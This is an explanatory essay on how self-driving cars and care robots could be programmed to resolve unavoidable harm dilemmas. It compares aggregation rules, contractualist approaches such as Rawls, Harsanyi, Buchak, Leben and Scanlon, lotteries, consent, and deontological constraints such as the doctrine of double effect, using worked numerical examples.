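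*Limited aggregation* adds up harms across people only where doing so is plausible. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people think one ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. Many also think one ought to save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", explains both judgements by adding up only the harms large enough to be relevant to the largest harm on the other side.

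Voorhoeve decides which harms are relevant by considering what a person could justifiably choose for herself. It would be wrong to save one's own finger rather than a stranger's life, so no number of lost fingers counts against a death. Bruises don't count either, so the motorcyclist lives. But a passenger could probably be excused for avoiding an injury of 70 even if a stranger suffered 90 as a result. If so, the harms in the running example are all relevant to one another, and the car still chooses "cyclist".

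A program would need a numerical cut-off. If a harm counts only when it is at least half the largest harm at stake, it must reach 45 in the running example, and all the totals stay the same. If the cut-off is 80%, a harm must reach 72. The passengers' injuries then no longer count, "barrier" scores zero, and the car hits the barrier. It is hard to see what evidence could show which cut-off is right.

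A car with three or more options also runs into a structural problem. Take the 50% cut-off and these options:

| Option | People harmed | Harm to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 300 |

Each option loses to another when they are compared in pairs, so the car has no best choice. A is better than B because harms of 50 are large enough to count against a harm of 90, and A's total of 90 is lower than B's 200. B is better than C because harms of 30 are large enough to count against a harm of 50, and B's total is lower than C's 300. But C is better than A because harms of 30 are too small to count against a harm of 90.

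The designer could instead compare every harm with the largest harm in any option, 90. The injuries in C are then too small to count, so the car takes C. If a van blocks the path to A, the largest remaining harm is 50, so the injuries in C count again and the car switches to B. Removing A, which the car would not have taken anyway, has changed its choice between B and C.

Philosophers still disagree about whether limited aggregation can survive objections of this sort. Hart (2025) defends it in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma* against a dilemma that Joe Horton presented as fatal. A cruder repair may suit engineers better. It adds up all harms of 10 or more and uses smaller harms only to break ties. This avoids both the circle and the switch, and it saves the motorcyclist. One harm of 10 then outweighs any number of 9s, which is hard to justify, but the mistakes near the boundary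 concern only minor injuries.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The objections so far concern fairness to whoever suffers the harm, but when that person is the passenger, consent is also an issue. *Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2015) describes a driverless car that can either collide with a school bus or drive off a cliff and kill its only occupant. The collision would involve 30 people, each with a one-in-three chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 10, compared with 1 for the cliff. If the other vehicle were a car with one person in it, the collision would cause only 0.67 expected deaths, and the driverless car should stay on the road.

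People might admire a driver who chose to go off the cliff, but it is different when a machine makes that choice for a passenger who never knew this could happen. The book's suggested remedy is for manufacturers to explain the policy in advance, though passengers who understood it might refuse to get in.

The psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan investigated this in six online surveys between June and November 2015. They published the results in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with notes. The 1,928 participants were US residents whom the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for 25 cents each. The main results were these:

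| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% agreed |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% agreed |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member rides with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
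| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car under such a law, or without one? | Median of 21 out of 100 with the law, 59 without |

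Approval in the second survey rose with the number of pedestrians saved, as you would expect from people who care about total harm. Participants who imagined a family member in the car didn't want to own a car that would make the sacrifice and were less willing to call the sacrifice moral, but their average moral rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want everyone else to have cars that minimise deaths, but want a car that protects themselves. A law could require cars that minimise deaths, but the researchers warn that it might lead to more deaths by putting people off driverless cars. Suppose that human drivers on some road network kill 1,000 people a year, that driverless cars would kill 100, and that a least-total-harm rule would save five of those 100. If the rule delayed the switch to driverless cars by one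 year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save as many. These figures are invented, but the rule would have to prevent a large share of the remaining deaths, or cause almost no delay, for the calculation to support requiring it.

The surveys record what a group of online workers thought in 2015 about cars that hardly any of them could have tried. Their stated willingness to buy is weak evidence of what they would actually buy, and the researchers said that the gap between 59 and 21 might not last. We also can't learn much about driverless taxis from questions about buying, since passengers only hire them. The Moral Machine website, a much larger project that came later, collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries, according to Kim and colleagues. Its dilemmas concern whom a car should spare, so the responses cannot show whether people have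 become more willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

### One setting for everyone, or a choice

If people want different cars, manufacturers could let each owner choose a moral setting. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that this would leave everyone worse off, including the owners who chose selfishly. They compare it to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone acts that way. The table gives an illustration, with invented figures for the expected harm to one owner:

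| Owner's setting | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | 20 | 40 |
| Protect own passengers | 10 | 30 |

The owner cuts her own expected harm by 10 if she picks the selfish setting, whatever the other cars do. Every other owner can reason the same way, and even people who would gladly minimise total harm if others did the same will give up once they see selfish drivers taking advantage of them. Everyone ends up with an expected harm of 30 instead of the 20 they could have had. Gogoll and Müller conclude that one setting should be mandatory. They think each person has reason to want the setting that minimises harm, since nobody knows what position she will be in when a crash happens.

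The argument works best for crashes between cars, where every owner could be either a victim or a beneficiary. It is weaker for crashes between cars and pedestrians. Owners who seldom walk might do best if every car protected its passengers, even though this would put people without cars at greater risk. Those owners would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. A mandatory rule could still be justified by fairness to pedestrians, but self-interested owners would have no particular motive to accept that justification.

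*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both ethics settings mandated by the state and those chosen by the owner, and argues that cars should have none. Neither the state nor the owner would then have to rank lives, but the car's ordinary emergency code would still determine who gets hurt.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would let the passenger choose the car's ethical setting. They fear that people will refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and that manufacturers left to themselves will favour their customers over pedestrians. Their imaginary knob has three modes: "altruistic", in which the car sacrifices its passengers to save others; "egoistic", in which it sacrifices others to save its passengers; and "impartial", in which it minimises the number of deaths. A parent could turn the knob towards "egoistic" when a child is on board.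 If the passengers are in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

A continuous version gives the passengers' lives a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and other people's lives a weight of 1 − *x*. The car scores each action by multiplying the weight by the probability of death and the number of people at risk, then picks the action with the lower score. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the one passenger, and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, staying on course would score only 0.28, so the car would not swerve, though a car that weighted all lives equally would.

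With harm scores in place of probabilities, the car in the running example hits the barrier if *x* is below about 0.39 and the cyclist if *x* is higher. The threshold is the same as before, and at that value a passenger's injury counts for about 64% as much as an outsider's. If *x* is exactly 1, harm to the cyclist and the pedestrians has no weight, so "cyclist" and "brake" tie. A designer would need to add a rule to break the tie, and the obvious one is to minimise harm to outsiders.

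Contissa and colleagues also have a legal reason for preferring the knob. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to escape serious danger, a defence called *necessity*. A passenger who set the knob to protect her own life might qualify, while a programmer in an office may not because he is not in danger. The passenger could still have to compensate the victims.

The knob brings back the problem that Gogoll and Müller describe, because each passenger has a reason to turn it towards "egoistic". Insurance might help. Contissa and colleagues expect higher premiums for passengers who choose to save themselves over others, which would give them a reason to choose a less selfish setting. But a wealthy passenger could easily pay the higher premium, and the pedestrian she endangers would have no say in her choice.

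## Choosing what each affected person could accept

A pedestrian has no say over a passenger's knob or over the least-total-harm rule. Contractualists start from that problem and look for a rule that even the person who fares worst could accept. The cyclist in the running example might refuse to suffer 90 to spare two strangers 70 each. But the passengers can refuse "barrier" for the same reason, and the pedestrians can refuse "brake". If everyone may veto an option that hurts them, the car has no options left, so contractualists have to explain which refusals are reasonable.

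### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. This "veil of ignorance" hides facts about them including their class, talents, aims and even psychological makeup (Buchak 2017, *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*). Each person cares only about her own interests, but she cannot tilt the rules in her favour because she does not know which rules would benefit her. Rawls calls this the *original position* and counts institutions as just if people in it would have agreed to them.

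Rawls argues that these people would choose by maximin. Each would pick the society whose worst position is least bad, since that position might turn out to be hers. This leads to his *difference principle*, that institutions should be judged by how their worst-off members fare. The same reasoning favours "barrier" in the running example.

Rawls did not think maximin was a sensible way to make every decision. According to Buchak, he gives three conditions for using it:

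1. The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.
2. She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The worst outcomes of the other options are far below that minimum.

Some crashes fit the last two conditions well. One example is the car that can either kill a motorcyclist or swerve and give 60 bus passengers bruises that score 2 each. If it swerves, nobody suffers more than 2. Someone who might be any of these people has almost nothing to gain if the car doesn't swerve, and she could die. The car saves the motorcyclist under maximin, as most people think it should, but not under the least-total-harm rule.

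The running example fits these conditions badly. "Barrier" guarantees that nobody suffers more than 70, but anyone would care a great deal about the difference between 70 and no injury. The worst outcomes of the other options, 80 and 90, are not much worse than 70, which is already terrible. So even someone who accepts Rawls's argument about institutions has little reason to use maximin here. In *Minimizing maximin*, Hubin (1980) goes further and denies that Rawls's arguments show maximin to be uniquely rational even in the original position.

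### The same veil with probabilities

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, before Rawls, to defend utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that a rational person behind the veil would assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility. With *n* people, she would value an option at

(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ

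where *u*ᵢ is the utility of being person *i*. This is just the average utility of the group. If utility falls in step with the harm score, the chooser wants the car to take "cyclist", as in the self-interest argument for the least-total-harm rule. If she especially dreads the worst injuries, her utilities will reflect that, and the result may change without any change in the rule.

Harsanyi argues against maximin with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Dying is worse than having a poor job, so under maximin he must stay in New York, however safe the flight is. By the same reasoning, he could never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to base a decision entirely on an unlikely disaster without considering how unlikely it is.

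Rawls would reply that the traveller can estimate the risk of a plane crash, while people behind the veil have no evidence about who they will be. He grants that if they used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable, but he denies that they should use any. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you are offered a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, you act as if the result you bet on were at least as likely as the other. In the same way, someone who follows maximin acts as if she were nearly certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that.

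The betting example shows that choices imply probabilities, but not that the probabilities should be equal. Harsanyi's better argument is the moral one that equal probabilities give everyone's interests the same weight, whatever anyone knows about the odds. This fits a crash quite well, because the car has a count of the people involved.

Harsanyi also gives counterexamples about medical care, which are relevant to programs that allocate organs. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with severe pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate.

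That follows only if the doctor identifies the worst-off person before treating anyone. If she compares outcomes instead, whichever patient goes untreated dies of pneumonia, so the worst-off person is equally badly off in both outcomes. Leximin then compares how the treated patient fares. The otherwise healthy patient would recover fully and the other would survive only a few months, so leximin favors treating the otherwise healthy patient, as Harsanyi does.

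Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority is harder to answer. Under the difference principle, a tiny benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to others who would still be better off than that person. Harsanyi imagines a very expensive treatment that would slightly help one severely disabled person, but that society could afford only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. In a crash, a car following maximin would injure a thousand people at severity 89 each to avoid injuring one person at severity 90.

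Rawls knew of such implications and accepted them. He thought sacrificing a worse-off person's interests for the greater benefit of others would treat that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that treating someone as a means normally refers to using their body or abilities, not to denying them a resource they never owned. He adds that if the phrase did cover such cases, it would apply even more strongly to someone who loses something important so that another person can gain something trivial.

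### Buchak's middle position

Harsanyi counts every position equally, and Rawls counts only the worst. Buchak argues for counting them all but giving more weight to the worse ones. She calls this view *relative prioritarianism*, because the weight given to each person depends on how badly off they are compared with the others.

The mathematics comes from Buchak's theory of individual choice under risk. Arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. The chooser starts with the worst outcome, which she is sure to equal or exceed, and then adds each possible improvement:

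*u*₁ + r(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + r(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, and so on. The function r describes her attitude to risk. If r(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(*p*) = *p*², an improvement she has an 80% chance of getting counts for only 64% of its size. In the extreme case, r(*p*) is 0 for every probability below 1, and the formula gives maximin.

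The table applies this to the running example, with each person's utility set at 100 minus the harm:

| Option | Worst-off person | Average | Weighted, with r(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 20 | 68 | 48.8 |
| Cyclist | 10 | 82 | 67.6 |
| Barrier | 30 | 72 | 55.2 |

The weighted figure for "cyclist" is 10 + 0.64 × 90 = 67.6, because four of the five people do better than the cyclist by 90 points. That option still scores highest by a wide margin, so the car steers into the cyclist.

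A more cautious chooser would use a higher power of *p*, but "barrier" comes out ahead only when the power exceeds about 6.1. Someone that cautious would prefer a certain gain of 26 points to a four-in-five chance of gaining 100. Only extreme concern for the worst-off therefore justifies "barrier" in this example.

Buchak says that someone who decides for a stranger should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you don't know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give slight relief for a pulled muscle. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk.

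The principle suits this problem well because a car's designer decides for strangers. But Buchak admits that it is hard to draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. A designer who wanted "barrier" would have to argue that a power above 6 is reasonable, and very few people make their own decisions that way.

### Leben's algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben turned Rawls's reasoning into a procedure for cars. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, has the car estimate everyone's probability of survival under each action, then choose what a self-interested person would accept in the original position. Danaher (2017), in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, works through an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can brake, which will not stop it in time, or swerve into a wall. The procedure runs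 as follows:

1. List the players. Here they are one passenger and four pedestrians.
2. List the available actions: "brake" and "swerve".
3. Estimate each player's probability of survival under each action.
4. Find the lowest probability under each action. It is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving.
5. Choose the action for which this lowest probability is highest. The car brakes.
6. If actions tie, mask the tied figures (leave them out) and repeat steps 4 and 5 with those that remain. If nothing remains to separate the actions, draw lots.

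| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The expected number of survivors is the sum of the five probabilities. By braking, the car gives up 2.78 expected survivors so that the worst-off person has a 5% chance of living instead of a 1% chance. If the pedestrians had the 1% chance and the passenger the 5% chance, the car would swerve.

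Step 6 can change the decision. Suppose a car must let either five people or one person die, and each victim would have the same low chance of survival. If the car masks all the tied figures at once, it removes all five victims from one side and the single victim from the other. Only safe people remain on both sides, so the car draws lots. If it masks one victim on each side, four victims remain on one side and none on the other, so it saves the five.

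In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) rejects Maximin+, his name for the method in his earlier paper, which masked all the ties at once. He prefers leximin, which masks one figure at a time, because Maximin+ can miss an obvious improvement. Suppose three people's payoffs are (1, 2, 2) under one option and (1, 1, 2) under another, where higher is better. The first option is better for the second person and worse for nobody. Maximin+ masks every 1, which leaves only 2s on both sides, so the car treats the options as equally good. Leximin masks only one 1 on each side, so the car compares the lowest remaining payoffs, 2 and 1, and picks the first option.

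The change addresses one complaint about the original algorithm, that it would choose at random between five lives and one. It makes no difference to Danaher's example, because 0.05 and 0.01 are not tied.

### Objections to the algorithm

Leben defends braking in such cases, as Danaher reports it, by saying that the result looks less strange to someone who takes the veil seriously and imagines not knowing which of the five she is. He adds that every moral rule has some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but some results are much harder to accept than others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 79% chance of surviving if the car swerved and a 24% chance if it braked, so she would need a strong reason to choose braking.

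The result also depends on a difference of four percentage points, which no one could estimate reliably from a crash database for a single collision. A designer could have the car treat probabilities within, say, five points of each other as tied. Leximin would then set aside one 0.05 and the 0.01 as tied, leaving three pedestrians at 0.05, and the car would swerve.

But with more options, this kind of tie can be inconsistent. A chance of 0.01 would tie with 0.05, and 0.05 with 0.09, but 0.01 would not tie with 0.09. Rounding to fixed bands would avoid this, though two nearly identical figures could then fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

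Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacks the argument from the veil, partly by questioning whether the people behind it are distributing the right kind of good. Rawls's theory is about *primary goods*, such as liberty and income, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is one. People who choose between such probabilities are choosing between gambles.

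Keeling also appeals to the Archimedean property, a standard axiom of rational choice. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some chance of C so small that she would still prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain. For example, most people would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid a painful bruise. Someone who followed maximin never would, because the worst possible outcome of the gamble would still be death. This states Harsanyi's point about the flight to Chicago more exactly.

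Rawls could answer that such axioms do not apply to people who have no probabilities. This answer is harder for Leben to give, because his algorithm uses probabilities from the start. It ranks a pedestrian's 5% chance of surviving above a 1% chance, as someone maximising expected utility would. The person behind Leben's veil therefore uses probabilities to judge what would happen to her in each role, but not to judge which role she will have. Leben needs a reason for treating these two kinds of ignorance differently.

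Another objection is that the algorithm gives people an incentive to be fragile. In Danaher's example, the car stays on course because the passenger's chance of surviving a crash with the wall is so low. If a better seat belt raised that chance from 0.01 to 0.06, the car would swerve, and her overall chance of survival would fall from 0.99 to 0.06.

Jesse Kirkpatrick raised a version of this objection about motorcycle helmets in *Slate*. Leben rightly replies that dilemmas are too rare to give riders a reason to go without helmets. His reply about fairness is less convincing. He says that the car does not "target" or "punish" anyone, since it is designed to improve the lowest chance of survival, and that leximin is fair by definition if it is the best rule from the original position. But the careful rider can accept that the car isn't designed to target or punish anyone and still object to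 being hit every time. Harsanyi and Keeling also dispute that leximin is the best rule from the original position.

### Comparing complaints

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a form of contractualism without a veil of ignorance, so everyone knows who they are and how an act would burden them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether someone's objection is reasonable depends on what objections other people could raise to the alternatives.

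A simple version of this test compares complaints. A person's *complaint* against an option is how much worse it is for that person than an alternative. The car rejects an option if someone has a stronger complaint against it than anyone has against an alternative. (Scanlon himself allows other grounds for objecting, such as unfairness, so a purely numerical test leaves out part of his theory.)

The test can disagree with maximin. Suppose a car is certain to hit pedestrian A. Under option X, it hits only A. Under option Y, it turns slightly, hitting A less hard but also knocking down a cyclist, B.

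| Option | Harm to A | Harm to B | Strongest complaint against the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 0 | A's, of 5 |
| Y | 90 | 60 | B's, of 60 |

Under maximin, the car chooses Y, because the worst-off person suffers 90 instead of 95. Under the complaint test, it chooses X, because A suffers terribly under both options and Y would seriously injure B to make A only slightly better off.

The complaint test seems to give the right answer in this case. A defender of maximin could argue that five points matter more to someone close to death, but they would have to matter more than twelve times as much to outweigh B's 60. A designer who believed that should probably change the harm scale instead of the rule.

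The two rules agree in the running example. Each person at risk would be injured under only one of the three options, so their complaint against that option equals the whole harm they would suffer. The strongest complaints are 80 against "brake", 90 against "cyclist" and 70 against "barrier", so the car hits the barrier. The rules can differ only when someone is harmed whatever the car does, as A is.

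The version of the algorithm in Leben's book moves partway towards complaints, perhaps unintentionally, because it scores how much each person gains or loses, not where they end up. In one example, Ethan starts with 12 units of primary goods and Sean with 34. One action would bring Ethan to 33 and Sean to 48, and another would bring them to 28 and 59. The smaller gain is 14 under the first action (Sean's) and 16 under the second (Ethan's), so leximin picks the second. Rawls's difference principle recommends the first, because it leaves Ethan, the worse-off person, with 33 instead of 28. The distinction doesn't matter when everyone starts unharmed, but it does for a program that allocates organs, because patients start in very different states of health.

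Comparing complaints, like limited aggregation, causes problems when there are more than two options. In the example, the car might also have an option Z, in which it misses A and kills B. If people measure their complaints against the best alternative for them, A has a complaint of 95 against X and 90 against Y, while B has a complaint of 100 against Z. The weakest of these is 90, so the car chooses Y. Adding Z therefore switches the car's choice from X to Y, even though the car doesn't choose Z. The designer can avoid this switch by comparing options in pairs, since X then beats both of the others, but pairwise comparisons can form cycles in other cases.

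The test compares one person's complaint with another's, so the number of people affected doesn't matter when the harms differ in severity. Like maximin, it would have the car inflict a harm of 89 on each of a thousand people to spare one person a harm of 90. Voorhoeve's principle of adding up only the relevant claims is one way to relax this.

Numbers can still matter when the harms are equal. If a car must kill either one person or another, their complaints balance. Scanlon argues that if a second person is added to one side, deciding by coin toss would ignore her presence. She could reasonably object to that, so her presence should break the tie. Leben gives a similar reason for masking one figure at a time. Michael Otsuka objects that the second person breaks the tie only in combination with the first, so Scanlon is combining people's claims after all. The objection has some force, but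 a designer may care more about saving the larger group than about whether the justification is purely contractualist.

### Giving everyone a chance

Taurek would reject the tie-break and draw lots. *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (Scharding, 2020) looks for a policy between drawing lots and always saving the larger group. It compares four policies for crashes in which somebody must die: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, or recognise everyone's interests. Scharding defends the last. The objection to killing fewer people is that a car which decides by numbers alone disregards the people in the smaller group. A policy that recognises their interests may still usually save the larger group.

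A weighted lottery is a rule that each affected person could accept. When a car can save either five people or one, it draws one of the six names at random and saves that person, along with anyone else whom the same action would save. The five have a five-in-six chance of being saved, and the sixth person has a one-in-six chance. An equal lottery would give each side a one-in-two chance. In the weighted lottery, each person in the larger group increases that group's chance, and the person on the other side still has some chance.

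With three options, the car needs two draws. Suppose all five people in the running example would suffer the same injury. The car draws one of their names and rules out the option that would hurt that person. It then draws again from the people still in danger, rules out a second option, and takes the one that is left. The results over 300 crashes would be roughly these:

| Method | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of hitting the pedestrians | Chance of hitting the barrier | People injured in 300 crashes |
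|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm or leximin | 100% | 0% | 0% | 300 |
| Weighted lottery | 53% | 23% | 23% | 440 |
| Equal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | 500 |

The weighted lottery would cause 140 extra injuries, 60 fewer than an equal lottery, in order to give the cyclist a 47% chance of escape. Parfit's argument against coin tosses is a reason against accepting those injuries for that chance.

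Lotteries also work badly when the harms are unequal. A car that drew lots between a death and a bruise would sometimes kill someone to prevent a bruise, so the designer would need to decide which harms are similar enough to settle by lottery. Crashes would also be harder to investigate, because two identical cars in identical crashes could hit different people. The manufacturer could record the random number that decided each case, but a bereaved family might not accept it as an explanation.

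The case for a lottery is strongest when using one does not make the overall outcome worse. If two patients have equally strong claims to a donor liver, one of them will get it whatever method the program uses, and a draw gives both an equal chance. The same is true when a care robot finds two residents on the floor with equally serious injuries. If it always went to the nearer one, residents who lived close to its charging station would consistently get help first. Drawing lots would remove that advantage, provided the longer journey did not worsen the injuries of the resident helped second.

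### When there is time to ask

The veil and the complaint test both concern what people *could* accept, because a car has no time to ask them. A care robot often has time, so Leben gives consent a separate role. His algorithm starts with default assumptions about what people value, such as health, and replaces them with the person's own preferences if she can state them. The more she stands to lose, the more carefully the robot must check that she understands the choice and that nobody is forcing her.

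Leben tests this on the case of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who developed gangrene in both feet. Doctors told her she needed an amputation, but she refused. She seemed competent in other ways but was in denial about her disease, and the doctors judged her unable to decide. Leben thinks a robot should set aside a refusal only if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to respond. If Northern clearly told the robot not to call an ambulance, it would have to do nothing.

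Leben admits that this may sound very counterintuitive. He has good reason to be cautious, since even doctors and judges find competence hard to assess, and a machine that overrode patients too readily would be dangerous. But his answer conflicts with his requirement that the robot check whether a person understands the choice. Someone who denies that her feet are diseased has not weighed amputation against death. A robot could respect her refusal of surgery and still call a doctor to talk to her.

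Consent helps less when people's interests conflict. A patient who declines a donor liver leaves it for someone else, and a passenger could agree in advance to the "barrier" option for herself. But she could not agree to it for the other passenger, who would suffer just as much.

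## Ruling out options before comparing the rest

A passenger whom the car drives into the barrier may object not only to how badly she was hurt, but also that it was wrong to injure her so that someone else could escape, since she was safe until the car turned. The least-total-harm rule, leximin and the comparison of complaints cannot account for this second objection because they depend only on how badly each person fares. Constraints can account for it by ruling out some options before another rule is applied to the rest.

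### Equal numbers, different verdicts

The usual argument for constraints compares cases with the same numbers of deaths. In Foot's Trolley Driver case, the driver of a runaway trolley can turn it so that it kills one workman instead of five. In her Transplant case, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. A rule that only minimises harm requires both the turn and the operation. Keeling points out that most people accept the turn and reject the operation, so something besides the amount of harm seems to matter.

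Because the surgeon and trolley cases don't resemble traffic, Keeling adds one with a self-driving car. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist slides into the pedestrians and kills them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, the impact kills the motorcyclist but deflects the skid, and the pedestrians are unharmed. Under the least-total-harm rule, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks this demands too much and that the car may brake.

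That conclusion is weaker than a constraint, because it means the car doesn't have to kill the motorcyclist but leaves open whether it may. A human driver could be content with that, but a designer has to choose which response to program.

### Killing and letting die

Foot explains the verdicts with two kinds of duty. Negative duties, which forbid harming people, are stronger than positive duties, which require helping them. The trolley driver will kill somebody on either track, so two negative duties conflict and it is better to kill one than five. The surgeon would kill one patient to avoid letting five die, which breaks a negative duty for the sake of a positive one. Keeling concludes that, if Foot is right, self-driving cars should be sensitive to the difference between killing and letting die.

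Foot's distinction probably doesn't protect the cyclist in the running example. The car is in the trolley driver's position, because it is itself about to hit the pedestrians. It would harm people under every option, so the distinction rules out none of the options. In Keeling's case, by contrast, the threat to the crowd comes from someone else's skid. A program that used the distinction would need to represent the source of each threat as well as its victims.

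*The New Trolley Problem*, by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, examines how doing harm differs from allowing it. In her examples, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In "Push", a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by rolling it onto Victor, who is trapped on the slope below. In "Non-Interpose", the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but would then reach the hospital too late. In both cases, either Bob or Victor will die, yet it seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on.

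On Woollard's account, Bob does harm in "Push" because an unbroken chain of facts leads from his behaviour to Victor's death. He pushes the boulder, it rolls, and it hits Victor. In "Non-Interpose", Bob's only connection to the death is that his car is not in the way. A negative fact like this normally breaks the chain, unless it goes against something everyone takes for granted.

This exception could matter a great deal for cars. If people took it for granted that a car steers away from the larger group, a car that failed to steer might count as doing harm. Woollard argues that the classification depends on how people understand a driverless car's behaviour, what types of car manufacturers build, and the terms on which society allows them on the road. It is also unclear whether a designer who programs a machine to do harm is in the same moral position as a person who does it directly. Woollard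 suspects that existing distinctions may not settle these questions, and that people may have to negotiate new ones for machines.

### Harm as a means

Another explanation of Transplant is that the surgeon uses the patient. The *doctrine of double effect*, which has its roots in Catholic theology, as Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, notes, permits some harms as side effects but not as means. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, built it into HERA, a software library for robots that have to judge actions. An action must pass five tests:

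1. The act itself is good or morally neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses a shorter list of three conditions, with a stricter final one that requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount. It also cites a large study in which people's choices in a series of dilemmas followed the doctrine, regardless of their backgrounds or the order of the dilemmas. This result is evidence that the doctrine describes how people judge, though they could all be making the same mistake.

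HERA builds on a formal version in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, which reduces the whole question to whether a logical formula is true. The robot needs a list of possible actions and their consequences, a number for the value of each, equations for what causes what, and a list of what it intends by each action. The fourth test then relies on a definition of cause. In a model *M*, under the chosen option *w*, *y* is a cause of *φ* if

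*M*, *w* ⊨ *y* ∧ *φ*  and  *M*₍¬y₎, *w* ⊨ ¬*φ*

In words, *y* causes *φ* if both happen and *φ* would not have happened if *y* had been removed and everything else had followed its usual course. A harm is a means to a benefit if it causes the benefit in this sense.

In the running example, the pedestrians escape because the car leaves its lane, so they would be safe even if the cyclist were unhurt. The cyclist's injury is therefore a side effect, as are the passengers' injuries at the barrier. If sparing the pedestrians counts as a benefit of 160, the benefit exceeds the harm by 70 for "cyclist" and by 20 for "barrier", so both pass the fifth test. The least-total-harm rule then picks "cyclist". The stricter test, which requires a significant margin, might rule out "barrier" but would be less likely to rule out "cyclist".

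Lindner and colleagues applied HERA to three dilemmas. It permits a bystander to turn a trolley from five people towards one, and it permits the crew of an overloaded boat to throw the biggest person into the sea, which saves the other three. It forbids a care robot to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie fails the fourth test because Mr. Smith's false belief causes him to exercise, and so makes him healthy.

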